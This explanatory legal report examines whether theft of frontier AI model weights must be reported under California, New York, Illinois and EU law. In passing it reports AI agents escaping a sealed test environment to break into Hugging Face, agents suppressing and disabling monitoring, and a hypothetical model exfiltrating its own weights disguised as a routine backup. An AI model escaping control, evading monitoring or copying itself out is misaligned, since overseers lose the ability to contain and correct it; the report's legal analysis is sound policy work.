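# Legal notification duties after the theft of frontier AI model weights

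## What is stolen when model weights are stolen, and what is a notification duty?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient, such as a regulator or a customer, about an event within a set time. When someone copies the weights of one of the most capable models without permission, the developer may have to notify someone under the AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act, American securities rules, data-protection law, or various sector rules and private contracts. Most of these rules were written with other events in mind, so the main question is whether the theft by itself creates a duty or whether something else must happen first, such as an injury, a loss to investors or the exposure of personal data.

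### Weights, checkpoints and frontier models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Program code is also needed to set the order of the calculations, but it is short by comparison and a skilled team can often rebuild it.

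Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that a crash does not erase months of work. A developer may hold many checkpoints of what the public thinks of as one model. Some may be only partly trained, while others have finished their main training but not the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Checkpoints without that later training could be worth more to some thieves than the finished model.

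"Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable models of the day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Model weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored as a file that can be copied. Leading developers mostly keep the size of their strongest models secret, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. Engineers often compress weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which would cut both the file size and the copying time to a quarter.

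A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of model weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company resets a stolen password. When customers use a hosted model, their requests go to computers the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy running elsewhere. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests, at a small fraction of the original cost, and can pass it on to others. Two things limit the damage. Running a very large model at a useful speed takes expensive chips, which many thieves lack, and the copy becomes outdated as better models appear.

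Most breach-notification laws deal with a different kind of loss from the theft of model weights. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), describes a fairly typical case from October 2026. An attacker used a supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data held for Uber, and Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on November 10. The data concerned identifiable people, who could take precautions once they knew.

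Weight theft differs from a breach of customer data in several ways. The owner still has the file and can go on selling the service, so it may not notice the theft. The thief need not access any customer records, though whether the weights themselves contain personal data is disputed. Any harm may come months later, when the thief or a later buyer uses the model in a way that hurts people who have never dealt with the developer, so nobody can list the victims on the day of the theft. The people best placed to use an early warning are probably governments, other developers with the same security weakness, and the operators of systems that a stolen model might help to attack.

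### Four ways to lose a model

"Theft" here covers several events, and a law may apply to only some of them, depending on its wording. In the simplest case, an outsider breaks in and copies the weights. This involves both unauthorised access and exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems that hold it.

A rule that mentions only unauthorised access leaves room for argument about insiders, because an employee with a legitimate login has authorised access and only the copying is wrongful. Insider theft is a real risk. In 2024 US prosecutors secured an indictment against a former Google software engineer for allegedly taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The indictment concerns trade secrets, which are a wider category than weights, and is not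 evidence that weights left Google.

A model might also copy its own weights out. Developers now let models work as agents that run programs and use networks with little supervision, and an agent that could reach the machines storing its weights could in principle send them elsewhere. There would be no human thief, and perhaps no person in possession of the copy, so any law that presupposes an intruder would fit the event badly. This scenario has become more plausible since July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment and broke into part of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

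Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains. The rival sends the stronger model questions in bulk, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The resulting model imitates the original but has different weights, because the rival never takes the original's.

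American agencies have still treated large-scale distillation as a security threat. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In the advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American frontier models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They say Moonshot drew heavily on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own Kimi-K3. The companies sent their requests through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud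 providers, and a grey market of proxies, or "transfer stations", that bypassed the American companies' geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers.

The agencies use "unauthorized access" to mean access, in breach of the terms of use, to a service that the developers sell. They also call distillation in general a legitimate and useful technique. Other writers use the language of theft more freely. Just Security describes people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024, and quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, who calls the practice theft. If those people took only answers, they exfiltrated nothing in the narrower sense of the word, because OpenAI's servers sent the answers out on request.

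A notification rule about stolen weights does not cover distillation, however much capability the rival gains. A rule about unauthorised access to computer systems might cover it if read generously, but it would be hard to say when the event took place. The distillers spread millions of requests over many accounts and providers so that no single provider would see the pattern. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious traffic, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud platforms. Sharing intelligence is a kind of notification, but developers are not legally required to follow the recommendation.

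### The public record

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. The weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta was distributing to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. They have circulated ever since.

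The closest recent case is that of Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but on November 9 it said the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second intrusion had occurred on October 24 through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks notified law enforcement and the affected customers, and it attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

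This incident is hard to count as a theft of frontier weights. Fireworks is not a frontier developer. "Incomplete" could mean models partway through training or files with parts missing, which would be very different losses. David, summarising the bulletin, says that the attacker reached the weights, not that the attacker copied them out. But the episode does show that weights are also stored outside their owners' buildings, and that a company can take about five weeks to learn that an intruder got near them.

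An absence of reports is weak evidence, because a developer can keep an intrusion quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Early that year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, so this was not a theft of weights. The New York Times first reported the incident in July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with it, and The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

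OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) adds that they also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. The two sources told the New York Times that the executives thought a public announcement unnecessary because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and that they did not regard the breach as a national-security matter, since they took the hacker for a private person without known links to any foreign state.

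Some employees saw the breach differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical programme on the safety of future AI, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that it was related to his security concerns.

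The stakes did look lower then. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the New York Times in 2024 that the theft of Anthropic's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. But the executives' first reason would apply just as well to a theft of weights, since a thief can take a whole model without taking any customer's information. Their second reason depended on a guess about who the hacker was, which the company made without asking the FBI. The executives might well have judged the matter differently if actual weights had been stolen, but the judgement was theirs to make.

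### The parts of a notification duty

A notification duty takes some of that judgement away from the company. How much it takes away depends on six parts, which any such duty has in one form or another:

1. Who owes it: the developer, a company that hosts the weights, or both.
2. The trigger, meaning the facts that must exist before the duty arises.
3. The state of knowledge that starts the deadline, which may be suspicion, reasonable belief or a formal finding.
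4. The recipient: a regulator, investors, customers, the people whose data is involved, or the public.
5. The content of the notice, and whether the recipient must keep it confidential.
6. The penalty for silence, and who can impose it.

The Fireworks case shows why the first of these needs settling. When weights are stored on a hosting company's machines, the host is likely to detect the intrusion first, while the owner knows what the weights can do. A duty that falls on the owner alone works only if a statute or contract requires the host to tell the owner.

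The main difficulty in designing a notification duty for stolen weights is choosing what triggers it. A legislator could choose unauthorised access, completed copying, a serious risk of harm, or actual harm. These may occur months apart, and the later ones may never occur. A developer may also be able to prove access but not copying, for instance when an intruder has deleted the logs. If the duty depends on copying, the developer must then decide for itself whether copying probably occurred, and it has an interest in concluding that it did not.

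An event triggers the notification duty, but the deadline usually runs from the company's knowledge of that event, which tends to come in pieces. *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), published by Notion, a workplace software maker and Fireworks customer, gives a dated account of how Notion learned of the breach. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which on inspection contained only synthetic test data. On November 6, Fireworks said the intruders might also have accessed customer data. It confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion wrote to the affected customers on November 9.

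If a law had given Notion 72 hours to give notice, whether its notice was late would depend only on when the period began. If it began with the first warning, the deadline would have been November 5, before anybody had told Notion that customer data might be involved. If it began with the message of November 6, the deadline would have been November 9, and the exact hour of the notice would matter. If it began with the confirmation, Notion would have had until November 11.

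What a notice should contain depends on who receives it. A developer can tell a regulator in confidence which weakness the thief used, which model was stolen and the most harmful things that model can do. Publishing the same details before the developer has fixed the weakness would help the next thief. Investors mainly need to know roughly how much the theft will cost the developer. A developer might therefore owe several notices with different contents about one theft, and notifying one recipient does not necessarily inform the others.

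How well a fine deters silence depends on both its size and the chance of discovery. If that chance is *p* and the fine is *F*, a company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever *p* × *F* was less than the cost of disclosure. A $2 million fine with a one-in-four chance of discovery has an expected cost of $500,000, which is small compared with what a frontier developer could lose in customers and investor confidence. Reputation and conscience also matter, and a failed cover-up can cost far more than the fine. But *p* may be low for a theft that removes nothing and doesn't interrupt operations. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public about fifteen months after staff heard of it, and only because two people talked to a newspaper.

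## Must the theft be reported under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois?

The theft usually does not have to be reported. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers, the companies that train models above a set amount of computation, to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. But under all three laws, a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer does not have to report the theft itself if nobody has been hurt yet. One kind of incident requires no injury and could cover a model that deceives its developer in order to copy itself out, but it does not cover theft by a person.

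California enacted the first of the three laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so most of the points below about California's wording apply to all three states.

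### The four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In paraphrase:

1. Someone gains access to the weights of a frontier model, alters them or exfiltrates them without authority, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
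3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The closing words of the first item limit it to incidents that result in injury, so an ordinary theft, which injures no one, is not reportable under it. The natural reading applies this condition to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object, the weights, and the condition comes after that object. A lawyer might argue that the condition attaches only to exfiltration, the last act in the list, so that unauthorised access would be reportable without any injury. That result would be odd, because a developer would have to report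 an intruder who reached the weights and left them alone, but not one who took them without causing injury.

The act's purpose supports a better argument for reporting, but it does not overcome the words "results in death or bodily injury". In their findings, the legislators called timely reporting essential so that public authorities hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and they directed that the act be liberally construed. A stolen frontier model is an emerging risk on almost any view. But liberal construction helps a court choose between possible meanings of a phrase, and every possible meaning of this one requires death or injury.

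SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident differently from its reporting provisions. Under the whistleblower definition, a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, and the model can be any foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model), however little computation was used to train it. A court would probably infer that the legislators left property out of the reporting definition on purpose.

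This wider definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it does not create a duty to report. The rules protect employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, who probably include the staff who guard the weights. These employees may go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The attorney general could therefore learn of a theft from an employee even when the company has no duty to report it. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none.

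Under the first item, one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Financial loss is never enough, so a developer would have nothing to report under this item if a thief used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts.

Causation is likely to be the harder question. If a thief copies a model in March and someone uses the copy to plan a poisoning in September, the theft has arguably resulted in an injury. But the poisoner might have found the same information elsewhere, and the developer may never learn which model the poisoner used. The reporting section of SB 53 does not require a developer to trace what happens to a stolen copy, so in practice the developer would depend on the police or the press to learn that the theft had become reportable.

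### Could a theft count as one of the other three?

The second item turns on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

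- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "storage" matters for theft because a developer that stores weights carelessly may contribute to whatever a thief does with them. Even so, the second item adds little to the first. If a stolen model helped someone build a weapon that killed 60 people, the theft would already be reportable under the first item because people had died. The second item extends the duty only to very large property losses in which nobody is hurt, such as $1.2 billion in damage from a cyberattack that a stolen model ran on its own. If the thief closely directed the same attack, the model would not be acting without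 meaningful human oversight, and the developer might not have to report anything.

If a model copies itself out, the loss of the weights might itself count as the $1 billion loss. The act defines property to include intangible property, a frontier model's secrecy may well be worth that much, and the model has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the three listed things. The argument fails if a human steals the weights, because the model has then done none of the three. The developer would answer that it has lost nothing because it still has the file, and that the act doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property loss. An attorney general could reply that the lost property is the secret, not the file. No court appears to have considered the point.

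The third item, loss of control, does not cover a theft that has hurt nobody, because it has the same injury condition as the first. Without that condition it might, since SB 53 does not define "loss of control" and, in ordinary English, a developer has lost control of a model once a stranger can run a copy of it.

The remaining item, deception by a model, is the only one that requires neither injury nor damage. An AI agent working inside a developer's systems might, for example, send its own weights to an outside server and disguise the transfer as a routine backup. This would deceive the developer and defeat its monitoring. It would probably also be good evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, since evading the developer's control is one of the listed kinds of conduct. The developer would have to report it unless someone had set up the situation as a test of such behaviour.

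Small changes to the facts would remove the duty. An agent that found an unprotected route to the internet and sent the weights out openly would have subverted the controls without deceiving anyone. If the transfer happened during a test of whether the model would try to escape, the exception for evaluations would apply, even if the weights actually left the developer's systems. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether the behaviour demonstrates a "materially increased" risk, a phrase the act does not define.

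Human thieves increasingly use AI tools. If an outsider breaks in with the help of another company's model, the fourth item does not apply, because the model must have subverted its own developer's controls. But a theft could be reportable if a dishonest employee instructs the developer's own internal model to help smuggle the weights out and hide the traces, because the text does not require the model to act on its own initiative. The same theft without the model's help would not be reportable.

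### How the injury condition came about

State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047 (2024), had a wider trigger. It would have required developers to report a theft or escape of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 the next year. Wiener now calls the veto a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

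According to the California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models*, Assembly amendments of September 5, 2025 added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to SB 53, including its requirement to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The governor signed the bill little more than three weeks later. The whistleblower definition, which has a wider condition and refers to foundation models, may be left over from the bill's summer wording. If so, the September amendments narrowed the reporting trigger by removing property damage and limiting it to frontier models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill as a whole, but this does not establish that anyone lobbied for the injury condition.

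New York's reporting requirement at first went further, but was later narrowed. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, used much the same formula as SB 1047. It required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer still had to make a judgement, but about risk rather than injuries. If someone had stolen a model that the developer itself rated as dangerous in biology or hacking, the developer would have found it hard to argue that the risk was no higher than before.

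Hochul signed that text on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. New York governors can agree to sign a bill instead of vetoing it if the legislature promises to pass changes afterwards, known as chapter amendments (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The amending bill, S8828, became law on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and replaced the whole 2025 article with a new one. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, including the injury condition.

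On a literal count, New York law required stolen weights to be reported, even without any injury, for a few days in March 2026. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Berman and Oberfield were already writing about the signed act on December 23, 2025, so the ninetieth day fell no later than March 23, at least four days before S8828 became law and moved the start to January 1, 2027. The duty has since been repealed, and summaries of the act that still mention theft as a trigger describe the old version.

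Illinois was the last of the three states to legislate. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first kind of incident requires death or bodily injury. All three states had adopted this condition by mid-2026, but only California had begun to enforce it.

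### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The states differ more in what happens once an incident is reportable.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
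| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

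All these deadlines start when a developer learns of a critical safety incident, not when it discovers a theft. If a developer discovers a theft in March and learns in September that the stolen model contributed to an injury, it must report within 15 days of the September discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The 24-hour rule mostly doesn't fill this gap for theft. It applies once a developer learns that somebody may be about to die or be badly hurt because of "a critical safety incident", but a theft doesn't count as one until someone has died or been injured. So if a developer learned that a terrorist group held its stolen weights and planned to use them the next day, the rule would not literally apply, though any sensible company would call the police anyway. It would apply if the group had already injured one person and threatened others, or if the model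 had got out by deceiving its developer.

New York's act starts the reporting period at a developer's determination "or" its reasonable belief, without specifying which prevails. A developer might try to count from its formal determination, which it can postpone, even if it had grounds for a reasonable belief a week earlier. That reading would give the reasonable-belief starting point little effect, and a cautious developer would count from whichever came first. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone. California's "discovering" is the vaguest of the three states' terms and could mean either.

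The Illinois duty to report incidents appears to begin on January 1, 2027, although commentators differ on the date. The act's last section makes the act effective on that day, and the section on reporting incidents has no start date of its own. By contrast, the section on safety frameworks begins with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028", and independent audits also start that year. Greenberg Traurig's summary states that many of the substantive obligations begin in 2028, which a reader could take to include incident reporting.

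The required report is short. California's form must have space for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York's form covers the same points. Illinois requires the report itself to include the first three. None of the acts expressly requires the developer to say which model was stolen, how the thief got in or whether the weakness remains open, although a useful description would presumably cover some of this. The acts also don't require the developer to tell the public, its customers or other developers with the same weakness.

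Every frontier developer must report, but the penalties apply only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates. A new company that had raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model, but had almost no revenue, would face no civil penalty under these acts for failing to report. A company that only hosts another firm's weights has no reporting duty under these acts. The attorney general can sue for the penalties in all three states, and in California and Illinois no one else can. New York's act also rules out private lawsuits under it, as does the civil penalties section of the Illinois act.

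A maximum penalty of $1 million is low for a company of that size, particularly when the alternative is telling a state government that a stolen model has contributed to a death. But the developer would also face civil claims over the harm, and evidence that it had hidden the theft from a regulator would hurt its defense. New York's act does allow a large developer to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, most obviously the thief.

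Three further provisions affect who reports what:

- New York's act reaches only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. An unreleased model that its developer trained and stores elsewhere may fall outside it.
- New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, if they would serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of thefts in which nobody was hurt, though a developer might object that the legislature had already decided the point.
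- SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore prevail over the duty to report to California.

### Models trained with less than 10^26 operations

All four kinds of incident must also involve a "frontier model", which the three acts define as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

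A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at about six operations for every weight and every token of training text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens. A model that used all of its one trillion weights for each token would pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. A trillion-weight model that used a fifth of its weights at a time would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Two models with files of the same size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

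The 10^26-operation threshold probably matters more than the legislators expected. In December 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. If that is also true under the statutory method of counting, the theft of one of those models would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, even if someone used the stolen model to kill people.

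The statutory method adds together several stages of training. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In symbols:

*C*(total) = *C*(original run) + *C*(fine-tuning) + *C*(reinforcement learning) + *C*(other material modifications)

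Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run. If it then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 8 × 10^25 and the law does not cover the model. If it uses 5 × 10^25 instead, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers it. The count also carries over when a developer makes a new version by training the previous one further, so a later version may cross the threshold although no single stage came close.

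Whether the theft of a particular Claude model would be reportable depends on which training stages Anthropic's figure covers. If it covers every stage, back to the first run of the earliest ancestor, the acts do not apply to the model. If it covers only the main training run, the acts could apply to some models.

Some of the computation that contributes to a model seems not to count toward its total. Developers often use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The smaller model is arguably new rather than a modification of the larger one, so the operations used to train the larger model would not count toward the smaller model's total. The definition does not mention the computation used to generate the material or to run experiments that the developer abandoned. As developers get more capability out of each operation, more of their strongest models could fall below a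 fixed threshold.

Stolen checkpoints can also fall below the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computation, but the acts define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a thief copies a checkpoint when the run has used only 7 × 10^25 operations, the company is a frontier developer, but the stolen file is arguably not a frontier model.

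California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. For these models too, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in injury. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify which models the definition covers. At present they mostly can't, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used.

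### Promises in published safety frameworks

Large frontier developers may owe a notification that the reporting sections do not require, if their own frontier AI framework commits them to it. SB 53 requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks. It must include how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million as one that fails to report an incident.

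A voluntary promise can thus become a legal duty. If a company promised in its framework to tell a federal agency within three days of confirming that its weights had been stolen, and then kept silent, California's attorney general could sue for the breach even if nobody had been injured. Depending on its wording, the promise might also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the law requires a framework only for frontier models, so the company could argue that a promise about smaller models was not part of the required framework.

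Much would depend on the framework's wording. A court can test a commitment such as "We will notify," but "We may consult the authorities where appropriate" lets the company decide that notice was not appropriate. SB 53 does not require a framework to include a promise to notify anyone of a theft, only a description of the company's approach to the subject. Because a company can be penalized for failing to follow its framework, it has a reason to describe that approach loosely. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, but it too leaves the content to the company.

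A developer can also withdraw a promise from its framework, but it must publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. Removing a notification promise after a theft would not excuse having already broken it, but a company could remove one before a theft if it accepted some bad publicity.

One public dispute has tested this kind of duty, though on a different subject. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments of its models, including of the danger that people lose control of them. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had not done so for its latest releases and may have violated SB 53. The group cannot itself sue for the penalty, but it could make the allegation because anyone can check whether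 a company has published a document. A broken promise to notify an agency in confidence would be much harder for outsiders to spot.

The rule against misleading statements may put some further pressure on a developer to disclose a theft. Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. Silence about a theft is not a statement, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. If it knew of a theft and wrote in a summary that its security had kept its weights safe, it would probably break the rule. It could avoid this by leaving the claim out. New York and Illinois have the same rule, and both also require large developers to follow their own frameworks,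 New York from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face but did not steal weights. The break-in gave California its first prominent occasion to apply the definition. Hugging Face found that the models were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state's later complaint describes an intrusion of roughly two and a half days involving about 700 autonomous agents.

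Pho reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. Apart from its scale, the conduct closely matched the definition of a catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

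It is less clear whether the episode was an incident of the fourth kind. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls designed to isolate them from the internet. This happened during an evaluation, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill. The state may have concluded that the models broke through the controls without deceiving anybody, or that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Either would be a narrow reading of the law. A developer whose model had copied itself out could cite that reading as a reason not to report.

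Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026. Xinhua lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but none under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta also wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

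Two of the allegations bear on how much the state learns from mandatory reports. The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents under test more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. A court has yet to rule on these claims. The office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, so the larger number emerged in an investigation that the state opened after a highly visible failure. A quiet theft of weights would give an attorney general much less reason to open an investigation.

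The complaint also mentions an incident that looks closer to the fourth kind. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively, during ordinary work rather than a test, OpenAI may have had to report it under SB 53. Whether OpenAI did so is not public, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

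In August 2026, after the incident, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed the law before its enactment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

There is no sign that the legislature acted on the request before the end of 2026. An undated copy of the codified reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal research service, matches the text enacted in 2025. News of OpenAI's request came on August 24, a week before the legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills that year. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed ensuring that developers report enough information about serious incidents to the government as a future task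 for California.

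## Must the theft be reported under the EU AI Act?

A developer probably must report the theft if the stolen model is already on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the AI Act as requiring developers to report stolen weights even if the theft has harmed nobody, and a voluntary code of practice gives them five days. This duty is much broader than the one in California, New York or Illinois. But the Act's definition of a reportable incident lists harms and does not mention theft, so a developer could dispute the Commission's interpretation. The Act may not apply at all to a model that its developer has never released.

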